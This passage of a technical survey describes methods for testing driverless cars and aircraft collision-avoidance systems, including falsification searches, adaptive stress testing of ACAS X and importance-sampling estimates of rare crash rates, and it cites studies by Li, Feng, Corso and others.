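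The 22.2% is the rate after training, which also requires runs of the whole scene. The rate does not estimate how often the car would crash on a real road, because the method deliberately steers towards collisions and Corso and colleagues chose the probabilities of the other drivers' actions without traffic data. To reduce the number of possible actions at each step from 7⁴ = 2,401 to 28, they allowed only one of the four cars to do something unexpected at a time. Their search therefore could not find collisions that happen only when two drivers make a mistake at the same moment.

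Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide a route into three types of situation: driving along a road, merging with traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. They argue that a car that drives safely and legally through each situation in turn will do so along the whole route, because it can react only to what it can see and each traffic rule applies to a particular place. They cite a mathematical proof of this claim.

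Within each type, testers look for the point at which a car switches from waiting to going. Suppose the taxi is waiting at a junction and must travel 20 metres to clear it. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², this takes 4.5 seconds, in which a car approaching at 50 km/h covers 62 metres. If the taxi's manoeuvre level assumes 3 m/s², it calculates 3.7 seconds and 51 metres. It makes a dangerous choice only when the other car is between 51 and 62 metres away. If testers place that car at random within 200 metres, about 6% of their tests fall in this range, and fewer still if they also vary its speed.

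Li and colleagues calculate such critical cases from the cars' braking and acceleration, and keep only those in which a safe course of action exists. They tested four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and those of the Carla and LGSVL simulators) and found major defects, including accidents, software failures and violations of traffic rules. Most accidents occurred because the autopilot switched from approaching carefully to crossing and overestimated what its car could do. This is a mismatch between two levels, as in the junction example. Other defects were harmless but inefficient, such as waiting too long and holding up traffic.

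In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) name two properties that most test methods assume. An autopilot is "rational" if passing a hard test means that it will also pass easier ones. It has "determinacy" if passing a manoeuvre from its starting point means that it will also pass from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked these properties. Such an autopilot may pass a test with a gap of 62 metres and fail one with a gap of 80. Testers therefore often cannot rely on Li and colleagues' earlier argument that they can skip the easier cases if a car passes the hardest ones.

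The argument about routes also has limits, which Li and colleagues state. They assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, and the 2025 paper covers only roads with clear markings and no temporary roadworks. Those conditions exclude Waymo's closed lanes. Li and colleagues also hold that traffic as a whole is safe if each car is safe within the space that the rules give it, so testers can examine one car at a time. The two identical cars in the earlier example overcorrected only when side by side, which is a problem for this view unless the tests of a single car include neighbours that react to it.

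### Modular and end-to-end designs

Engineers can test components separately only if the system has separate components. Some developers would rather train one network to do the whole job.

Sifakis and his co-authors want to keep the components separate. The hybrid design that Sifakis and Harel prefer leaves the decisions to conventional software, so engineers can state what each decision should be and check it. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues goes further and recommends designing autopilots for rationality and determinacy from the start, because without these properties no test method can give strong guarantees. However, its results also show that written rules alone do not make a system behave consistently. A program that switches between control strategies at fixed thresholds can pass a hard test with one strategy and fail an easier test with another.

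Developers of end-to-end systems argue that any interface fixed in advance discards information. A list of objects with positions, speeds and labels omits a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder or an officer's half-raised hand. Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo argue in *EMMA* (2024) that errors accumulate from one module to the next and that interfaces designed beforehand may not suit unfamiliar surroundings. Their research model plans a car's path largely from camera images. The system in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning, but they exchange learned signals instead of fixed lists, and engineers train them together to plan well. Both papers evaluated planning mainly on recorded drives, which can't show how a car's errors would build up over a trip.

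The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco give this argument some support. In both, the sensors picked up information that could have prevented harm, but it was lost before the car chose its manoeuvre. But engineers can also design an interface to pass on more information. The train controller receives a confidence with each position, and Uber's system could have passed on the pedestrian's track however it labelled her. To do this, engineers have to foresee what the next level will need. They don't have to with an end-to-end network, but the network learns to keep only the information that improved its performance in training, and very few training examples show a person trapped under a car.

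An end-to-end design removes most of the shortcuts available to testers. They can't replace 60,000 combinations with 1,017 separate tests, because the network has no separate modes, manoeuvres and trajectories. They also can't assume perfect perception, as Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia do, because no identifiable output represents what the car has perceived. After retraining, they have to treat the whole system as new, since a change meant to improve merging may also affect how the car responds to cyclists. However, there are no contracts between modules to get wrong, and every closed-loop test exercises the complete system.

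The two designs also differ in what investigators can learn after a crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within tenths of a second because Uber's software recorded each label and predicted path. A network that turns images directly into commands leaves a record of its inputs and outputs, but no label for the pedestrian. Developers can train such a network to also report the objects it detects, as with EMMA, but its commands may not depend on that report.

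Contracts can still apply to the output of an end-to-end system. A separate program can check each path the network proposes and reject any that needs more grip than the road provides or passes too close to an obstacle. The checker has a short specification, so engineers can test it thoroughly even if they can't test the network that way. It also needs its own information about the scene. If a checker in the Tempe car had relied on the same labels and predictions as the planner, it would have approved the same path until about a second before the impact.

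## Searching for failures automatically

Testers can't divide an end-to-end driving network into parts, but they can change what happens around the car in a simulator and watch how the car responds. Falsification automates this. It doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, so the same search can test a neural network, conventional software or a mixture of the two.

### From a requirement to a score

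The tester first writes the requirement in a form that a computer can check. A common choice is signal temporal logic, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe as widely used for this purpose. It combines comparisons between measured quantities with terms such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". For a driverless taxi following a van, the requirement "always keep at least 2 metres from the van for the next four seconds" becomes

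□[0,4] (d ≥ 2)

where d is the gap in metres, □ means "always", and the brackets give the period in seconds.

The program then gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. At any moment, the taxi's margin is d − 2. "Always" means that the worst moment counts, so the score for the run is

ρ = minimum over time of (d − 2)

Suppose the van brakes, and the search can choose how hard. Three short runs might give these results:

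| Van's braking | Gap after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 10, 9, 7.5, 7 and 7 m | +5 |
| 4 m/s² | 10, 8, 5, 3 and 3 m | +1 |
| 5 m/s² | 10, 7.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5 m | −0.5 |

A pass-or-fail test would treat the first two runs alike, but the scores show that the second came much closer to failure. An optimiser, a program that searches for the input with the lowest score, can use this difference to choose the next input. The score fell by 4 when the braking rose by 2 m/s², so a straight line through both results reaches zero at 4.5 m/s². The optimiser tries 5 m/s² next and finds a failure.

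The other terms have similar rules. "Eventually" takes the best moment instead of the worst, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They are safe as long as either distance is large enough, so with h and v for the two distances, the score is

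ρ = minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the score at that moment is 2,500. The score stays at 2,500 if the vertical distance shrinks to 150 feet, so the optimiser can't use it to detect the increased danger. Testers can put both distances on a common scale, but only if they know in advance how widely each varies.

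A score also reflects only what the tester put into the requirement. If a taxi is required only to keep its distance from everything in front of it, it can meet the requirement by never moving. Testers can rule this out by adding that the taxi must eventually come within a few metres of its destination.

### Four ways to search

Searching over a single braking value is easy, but if the van can change its braking every half-second for ten seconds, the optimiser has to search over 20 values. Each extra second adds two more.

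Evolutionary search works much as EVITA does, but keeps, combines and alters the runs with the lowest scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to estimate the score of each untried run, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The optimiser then picks a run that is predicted to be dangerous or whose score is very uncertain. Tree search builds a run step by step, so once the van has braked gently for three seconds, the program can try several continuations from that moment. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses the next disturbance based on the current situation, with a reward for bringing the system closer to failure.

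*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that such searches have found failures in benchmark problems using a fraction of the computation that random simulation needs, and sometimes where random simulation found none. The table combines its account of the methods' weaknesses with that in Corso and colleagues' survey.

| Method | What it needs | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | only the score of each finished run | it can take a great many runs, has many settings to tune, and may miss the worst case |
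| Bayesian optimisation | only the score of each finished run; it suits slow simulators, because it needs fewer runs | many disturbances, many past runs to fit, or sudden jumps in the score |
| Tree search | a simulator that can return to an earlier moment or replay a run exactly | long runs, for which the tree becomes too large |
| Reinforcement learning | usually the state of the simulated world at each step | training takes many runs and can be unreliable |

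A search that only makes small changes to its best run so far can also miss more serious failures. For example, it may keep varying a scenario with a hard-braking van and never try one with a cyclist, which would have led to a crash. Some tools therefore alternate between exploring widely and refining the most promising runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

The run with the lowest score is often absurd. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment and causes an unavoidable crash. The paper's method looks for the most likely failure instead of the most extreme one.

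For this, testers need a model of how probable each disturbance is. Let s be the state of the simulation, which includes the system under test and its surroundings, and let p(x | s) be the probability of disturbance x in that state. The method looks for the run with the largest product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all runs that end in failure. It treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the actions are the disturbances. The reward has three parts:

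- At every step before the end, the program receives log p(x | s), which is lower for less probable disturbances.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure gets the highest total. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and another requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the other steps are equally probable, the totals differ only by what these disturbances contribute, which is −6.9 for the first crash and −9.2 for the second. The first crash, which is ten times as probable, therefore gets the higher total. The bonus has to be large, because otherwise an uneventful run of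 ordinary disturbances would get a higher total than any failure. The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method to test ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large aircraft already carried. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. ACAS X was still a prototype during the tests, and its developers received the results.

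The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not read or save the state s. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the search choose random seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that with seeds, testers also do not have to control every part of a complicated simulator directly.

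Each simulated encounter lasted up to 50 seconds. All the aircraft carried ACAS X and had error-free sensors. The pilots always obeyed its instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The disturbances were the pilots' turns and changes of speed throughout the encounter, and their climbs and descents when no instruction was in force. A statistical model based on radar records of American air traffic supplied the probabilities of these manoeuvres. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

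The search built a tree of seeds, with up to 2,000 simulated runs for each two-aircraft encounter. At each point in the tree, it usually chose the seed with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward that has followed that seed, N is how often the search has visited the point, n is how often it has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have worked well, and the second favours those it has seldom tried. From time to time it added a new random seed. The output was the sequence of seeds with the highest total reward, which engineers could replay to examine what went wrong.

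The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then steered them towards one, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions.

Most failures had several causes. In one group, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an instruction to climb or descend but before the pilots responded. The aircraft that had been above was now below, so obeying the instruction brought it back towards the other. Other failures involved very fast turns, or pilots who first did the opposite of what they were told. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues consider these sudden manoeuvres even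 rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive earlier traffic warnings that the simulator left out.

The most useful finding may have come from the three-aircraft encounters. The systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same vertical speed and kept flying towards each other. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The search found it without being directed to it, which is some evidence that the method finds real design faults.

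### Comparing two systems

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran two simulations with the same seeds, one for each system, and changed the reward to give a bonus for a near collision in the ACAS X simulation and a penalty for one in the TCAS simulation. Among 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. When they swapped the two systems, it found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed.

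The 28 runs came from 10 encounters, and the 39 runs came from 22. It is better to compare encounters than runs, because several runs can be variations on one encounter. Neither comparison measures how much safer ACAS X is. For that, Lee and colleagues cite separate random simulations, including one of nearly 6 million encounters in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20%.

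The search also shows where each system is weak. ACAS X warns later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one run, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet a second, and TCAS warned both pilots early enough but ACAS X did not.

One TCAS failure resembles the delayed controller that corrects errors after they have changed. Two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its instructions just as the aircraft crossed. By the time the pilots responded, the instructions were bringing the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, the pilots again responded late, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before they nearly collided.

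A developer can compare the old and new versions of one program in the same way, to find situations that the new one handles worse. This can reveal a bad update before any car installs it, but the new version still needs failure-free miles.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A model based on radar records keeps simulated pilots fairly realistic. Many tools for testing driverless cars have no such model, and their searches often produce crashes that reveal little about the car. Li and colleagues (2025) judge test methods by their effectiveness and validity. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and a valid one produces results that reflect what it is meant to measure. They conclude that many methods fail to meet both criteria.

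False rejection, in which a car fails a test that it could not have passed, threatens the validity of the results. Li and colleagues collected analyses of who caused the crashes that various tools had found. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 crashes (79%) found by AV-Fuzzer and 10 of the 31 found by DriveFuzz. When testers placed the other vehicles at random and had them drive at constant speed, those vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes.

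Crash counts can also contain many duplicates. DoppelTest, the tool that Cavaleri and colleagues compared with EVITA, generated 52 crashes in one evaluation. Li and colleagues report that only 4 were distinct, and that the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to what the car should do. EVITA's advantage in kinds of collision is therefore more informative than its advantage in total collisions.

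Li and colleagues' remedy is to use their calculated critical cases, in which the car must give way to law-abiding traffic and has a safe course of action. But people run stop signs, and a good driver can sometimes avoid hitting them. A test programme limited to law-abiding traffic would not check whether the car can do the same.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, search for crashes for which the car being tested is responsible. They compare the car with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from a United Nations vehicle regulation. If the model driver would have avoided the crash in the same encounter, they hold the car responsible. At every step, their program picks the nearby vehicle that poses the most credible threat, and a learned policy steers it. They train the policy first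 to move the vehicle plausibly and then to cause crashes for which the car is responsible.

In simulations based on city traffic, the model driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that the program produced, about twice the share for the best competing generator. Two alternative model drivers would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%, and all three would have avoided the same 73.8%. Whether a particular crash counts as avoidable can therefore depend on how quickly and how hard the model driver brakes. Without retraining the program, the avoidable share was 76.4% on Chinese highways and only 57.5% at German roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side and braking helps less.

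These results were measured in simulations with research planners, and they describe the quality of the tests, not how often any car would crash. Filtering by blame can also discard encounters that reveal software faults. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, for example, a software fault made the taxi drag a pedestrian after hitting her. This method would discard that encounter if a careful driver would have hit her too.

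### Tests that are too easy

The opposite mistake is false acceptance, in which a car passes by luck. Li and colleagues describe two cars that approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If testers place each car at random within 200 metres of the merge, a car that ignores all other traffic will pass about 90% of the tests. Li and colleagues therefore keep only tests that the car would fail unless it changed its speed.

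They applied such tests to the eight open-source autopilots in four types of situation, such as changing lanes and crossing a junction. Each autopilot failed in at least two of the four types by misjudging when to stop waiting and go. The highest failure rate was 71.5%, in tests at junctions with give-way signs. The rate would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because these tests concentrate on borderline cases.

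All four end-to-end systems failed easier tests after passing harder ones, but only one of the four modular systems did. In one test, an end-to-end system called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car should have made no difference.

Such inconsistency makes automated search harder. An optimiser takes a run that nearly failed and makes it slightly more difficult, which helps only if the car behaves similarly in similar situations. An inconsistent car has some failures in situations close to those it handled well, which the optimiser is least likely to test.

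### Learned predictions and language models

A simulated run can be slow, so some testers train a model to predict which situations will cause a failure and simulate only those. The training data usually come from a stand-in for the system under test, and the stand-in may fail in different situations. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, correct the predictions as results arrive from the system under test. They draw a fixed share of tests from ordinary conditions and the rest from situations the model predicts are risky. In their experiments, the corrections made the search more efficient.

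Yang and colleagues point out that the ordinary tests guarantee that the search will eventually reach every failure, but this can take a long time. If ε is 10%, a failure that the model doesn't predict turns up only a tenth as often as in purely random testing. If random testing needs 10 million runs on average to find it, this method needs 100 million.

Language models could take over work that people still do by hand, such as writing scenarios and reading logs. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a loop for testing drones. A developer might ask for a test in which a drone searches for a missing person in a forested canyon with wind and poor satellite navigation. The language model turns the request into a structured scenario and then into commands for a particular simulator. If the drone loses sight of the person, the model examines the log, suggests a cause and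 writes new scenarios, for example with stronger gusts, to test whether that cause is right.

This is an early design, and Agrawal and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works. They say automating such tasks could reduce the effort by 50% to 80%, but that figure comes from interviews with practitioners. They warn that a language model may give a confident but wrong explanation, especially when a failure has several causes. They want every explanation to cite specific moments in the log, and a developer to review it. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem, that language models' verdicts on who caused a simulated crash sometimes differ from people's.

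### When the search finds nothing

If a fleet completes 3,000 random trips without a failure, that is evidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A search that finds no failure in 3,000 runs doesn't provide the same evidence, because the optimiser chose the runs and most of them may have tested one harmless variation of a scenario in which a van brakes.

Pedrielli and colleagues consider this the main reason why falsification has had no place in certification. Their method, Part-X, estimates what the search has missed. For the taxi and the van, it would start with all combinations of braking and initial gap, divide them into regions and fit a separate statistical model to the scores in each. It labels a region as safe or failing if the model's estimates are certain enough, and otherwise divides it further. It produces a map of where the failures lie, an estimate of the share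 of combinations that fail, and a probability that any failure exists.

Pedrielli and colleagues demonstrated Part-X on standard mathematical test functions and a benchmark problem based on the F-16 fighter. The method assumes that the same input always produces the same run and that, within a small enough region, the score changes without sudden jumps. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for autopilots that behave inconsistently. The share of failing combinations is also not a failure rate. If 3% of combinations fail but all of those involve a van braking harder than vans usually do, the taxi will fail in far fewer than 3% of its encounters with braking vans. To calculate the rate, testers need a realistic simulator and data on how often each combination occurs.

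Testers can also judge an unsuccessful search by how much it covered, but they have no agreed measure of coverage. Corso and colleagues' survey describes several. Dispersion is the greatest distance between any untried combination and the nearest one that testers have tried. Discrepancy compares a region's share of the tests with its share of all possible combinations. If a quarter of all combinations involve hard braking but only 5% of the tests do, the discrepancy for hard braking is 20 percentage points.

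Both measures work well with two or three disturbances, but with 20 there are too many combinations to cover. Testers can instead measure how many of the conceivable traffic states their runs have reached, but many of those states may be impossible to reach, so nobody knows what a complete score would be. Some testers stop when further runs reach few new states, which may mean either that they have seen nearly everything or that the search is stuck.

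Evenly spread tests can also miss whole types of road. Li and colleagues treat road layouts and traffic movements as separate things to cover. They note that the widely used driving simulator Carla has only two roundabouts across its ten built-in maps. A tester who picks random routes on these maps could run thousands of tests and learn very little about how the car handles a roundabout.

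## Estimating rare failure rates by simulation

A search can show that a taxi will hit the van in front if the van brakes hard enough, but not how often this would happen in a year of traffic. To estimate that, testers have to simulate situations in the same proportions as on the road, or use other proportions and correct the result.

The first option is simple but expensive. Suppose the taxi fails on a fraction μ of its trips, and testers simulate N random trips under realistic conditions. The relative error of the resulting estimate, meaning the typical size of the error as a fraction of μ, is about

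1/√(Nμ)

Nμ is the expected number of failures, so estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures whatever the rate, much as in road tests. If the taxi fails on one trip in a million, the developer would need to simulate about 100 million trips. At one minute of computing per trip, the simulations would take 190 years on one computer or about ten weeks on 1,000, and the developer would have to repeat them after each update.

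### Importance sampling

The second option is importance sampling. Let x be everything random in a run, such as when the van brakes and how hard. Let p(x) be its probability in real traffic, and let F(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)·F(x) over all possible runs. Testers choose a second distribution q(x), called the proposal, and multiply and divide by it:

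μ = Σ p(x)·F(x) = Σ q(x)·[F(x)·p(x)/q(x)]

The right-hand side is the average value of the bracket over runs drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw N runs from q and estimate the failure rate as

(1/N) Σ F(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run.

For example, suppose the van brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and the taxi hits it on one in 1,000 of those trips. If testers make the van brake hard in half of all runs, such runs are 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. Out of 200,000 runs, 100,000 involve hard braking and about 100 end in a collision. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or one in a million. Without making hard braking more common, testers would need about 100 million runs to see 100 collisions.

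Testers need fewer runs if they know which kinds of hard braking lead to a collision. If they can make failures occur in 1% of runs, and every failure has the same weight, about 10,000 runs are enough. The best possible proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real traffic. Every run would then have a weight of exactly μ, so a single run would be enough to find μ, but testers would need to know μ already to construct such a proposal.

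### How a proposal can mislead

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, if q gives some probability to every failure that can happen in real traffic. Suppose the taxi fails in only two ways: it hits a braking van on one trip in two million, and it hits a cyclist riding out of a side street equally often. If the testers know only about the vans and their q never produces the cyclist, the estimate settles at half the true rate. Its calculated error still shrinks with more runs, just as it would if the estimate were right.

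The proposal must make the collision with the cyclist frequent enough to show up in a test. Suppose it produces this collision in one run in 10 million, a fifth as often as real traffic does, so the collision has a weight of 5. A test of 10,000 runs then has a 99.9% chance of missing the collision, which leaves the estimate at half the true rate. If the collision occurs once, that run adds 5/10,000 to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many thousands of tests, but in practice nobody repeats a test that many times.

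A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from p itself, as Yang and colleagues' search does. If that share is 10%, q(x) is always at least a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. However, this doesn't make unforeseen failures quicker to find.

Long runs cause a further difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A good proposal therefore leaves most steps unchanged. Suppose a simulated car drifts slightly left or right ten times a second with equal probability, and the proposal raises the chance of left to 61%. Changing one step this way has little effect, but a 20-second run has 200 steps. If the drifts don't affect whether the car fails, changing all of them adds enough variation to the weights to multiply the number of runs needed by about 20,000. Changing only five raises the number by less than a third.

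### Proposals that improve during the test

Adaptive importance sampling uses the results of earlier runs to improve the proposal q. One well-known version, the cross-entropy method, draws runs from q, selects those that failed or came closest to failing, fits a new q to them and repeats. It can go wrong if the first failures are all of one kind, because the new proposal will then produce more of that kind and fewer of the others.

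In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) developed a method for long runs. They train neural networks to choose a distribution for the next step's disturbances based on the current state of the simulation, and they use the same networks at every step. Their largest problem has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, so the networks handle six quantities at a time, while a proposal for the whole run would have to cover 1,200.

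The program keeps a set of simulated runs. In each round, it generates new runs with the current proposal and scores each one. The score is the run's natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the run comes closer to failure. A new run always replaces an old one if its score is higher. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old score. The program then trains the proposal to make the runs now in the set more probable. This training includes near misses because almost no run fails at first, but the final estimate counts only failures.

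Delecki and colleagues compared methods on four simulated systems: a pendulum that a controller keeps upright, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. They gave each method 50,000 runs to estimate the failure rate and repeated the test ten times. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true rate.

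| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method missed one type of failure in the pendulum test. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true rate and varied little between repetitions, so repeating the test would have given a tester false confidence. The state-dependent method found failures in both directions.

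The adaptive method's accuracy is hard to measure precisely. The "true" rates come from 10 million ordinary runs, and the pendulum failed in only about 200 of those, which leaves an error of about 7% in the rate used for comparison. The failures also occur in at least 20 of every million runs. For much rarer failures, testers could not do enough ordinary runs to check whether an adaptive method had missed something.

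### Multilevel splitting

Another technique, multilevel splitting, needs no proposal. Testers choose a measure of danger, such as the gap between the taxi and the nearest vehicle, and set a series of levels leading to a collision. They simulate ordinary traffic and save the state of each run that reaches the first level. They then start many new runs from those saved states, with new random events, and see how many reach the second level, and so on. The failure rate is the product of the shares:

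μ = P(level 1) × P(level 2 after level 1) × … × P(failure after the last level)

If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs get through each, the failure rate is one in a million. An event that happens one time in ten is easy to measure, so under ideal conditions 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, give an error of about 10%.

The simulator must be able to return to a saved moment, as in tree search, and the measure must reflect the danger as it builds up. When a cyclist suddenly appears from behind a parked van, the gap drops from comfortable to zero without passing through the levels at which the program would save and copy the run. The new runs also share histories, so if all the runs that reach the fourth level descend from two of the original ones, the testers have explored only two ways of getting into danger.

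### Traffic that turns dangerous at critical moments

A University of Michigan group that includes Liu and Feng has applied importance sampling to whole journeys through traffic. They start with a model of ordinary traffic, which they call the naturalistic driving environment. The model uses recordings of real driving to assign a probability to each manoeuvre a simulated driver could make in each situation, and these probabilities determine p(x). Because crashes are too rare in the recordings to model directly, Liu and colleagues add human error. At any moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to dangerous lane changes, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

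Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that a few hostile changes to this traffic could greatly reduce the required mileage without biasing the result. In the group's current version, the program calculates the criticality of each manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle might make:

criticality = P(manoeuvre) × P(crash after that manoeuvre)

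Suppose a driver beside the taxi has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in and a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard. Cutting in would cause a crash one time in ten, and braking hard would cause one 1 time in 1,000. The criticality of cutting in is therefore 10 in a million, and that of braking hard is 1 in a million, so the program mainly makes the driver cut in more often. For each vehicle, it adds up the criticality of the manoeuvres, and it changes the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest total. When no nearby vehicle could cause a crash, the program changes nothing and the weight of the run stays the same.

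To estimate the chance of a crash, the program needs to predict how the car under test will respond. Because that response isn't known in advance, Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver instead. If the car handles a situation much worse than a person would, the program may not classify the situation as critical, and the failure will then appear in simulation only about as often as in ordinary traffic. This could be a significant limitation if, as they report, most crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen in unremarkable conditions.

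### Dense reinforcement learning

A neural network might find better moments and manoeuvres than a formula. The group first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train one to make a simulated car crash by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to it. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which gave about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step. The network made no progress, because it received a reward only at the end of a run and the training could not pick out the few steps that had affected the outcome.

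Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, solved this by training the network only on critical steps, those at which a crash was in prospect. If a run has 100 steps and only steps 40, 41 and 68 are critical, the network trains on those three as if they were consecutive. Runs without a critical step are dropped. When the task was to cause crashes, this removed 80.5% of runs and 99.3% of steps. The group proved that the method removes a similar share of the random variation in the training signal without biasing the signal. The same network, which had previously learned nothing, then learned to cause crashes.

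Estimating a crash rate is harder than causing crashes, because the estimate also depends on each crash's weight. The reward for a run is zero if there is no crash and negative if there is one, with a larger penalty for a crash with a larger weight. Most of the error in the estimate comes from rare crashes with large weights. The penalty trains the network to produce these crashes more often, because the network can reduce the penalty only by making them common enough for their weights to fall.

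When Feng and colleagues trained the network for this reward on data collected with its own latest policy, the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, even though crashes had become more and more frequent during training, which looked like progress. The researchers avoided this by collecting the data with a separate policy that stayed the same throughout.

The basic experiment simulated a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in about one run in six million in ordinary simulation, and in one in 310 in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs, while the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the runs were weighted unequally. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have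 been enough.

The reduction was similar in longer runs and at a simulated German roundabout, and somewhat smaller, at a factor of 940, for 25-kilometre trips. The group also tested a real Lincoln car running the open-source autopilot Autoware on two closed tracks. The other vehicles were simulated, and the car received their positions as if they were on the track. The estimates took 156 laps on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million laps on each. The claimed speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times therefore combines simulation and track results, with the highest figures coming from the tracks.

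These comparisons count test runs and leave out the computing needed to train the simulated traffic. For the basic experiment, Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million ordinary runs. Those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed a 25% difference in crash rate. No such check was practical for the track tests, because it would have required driving 20 million laps.

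### The Michigan behavioural safety assessment

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a two-part assessment that outside testers can apply to a driverless car without knowing how its software works. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the car crashes by running it in the group's simulated traffic, where other vehicles drive naturally except at critical moments. Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The operating domain was daytime city driving in good weather at up to 30 mph.

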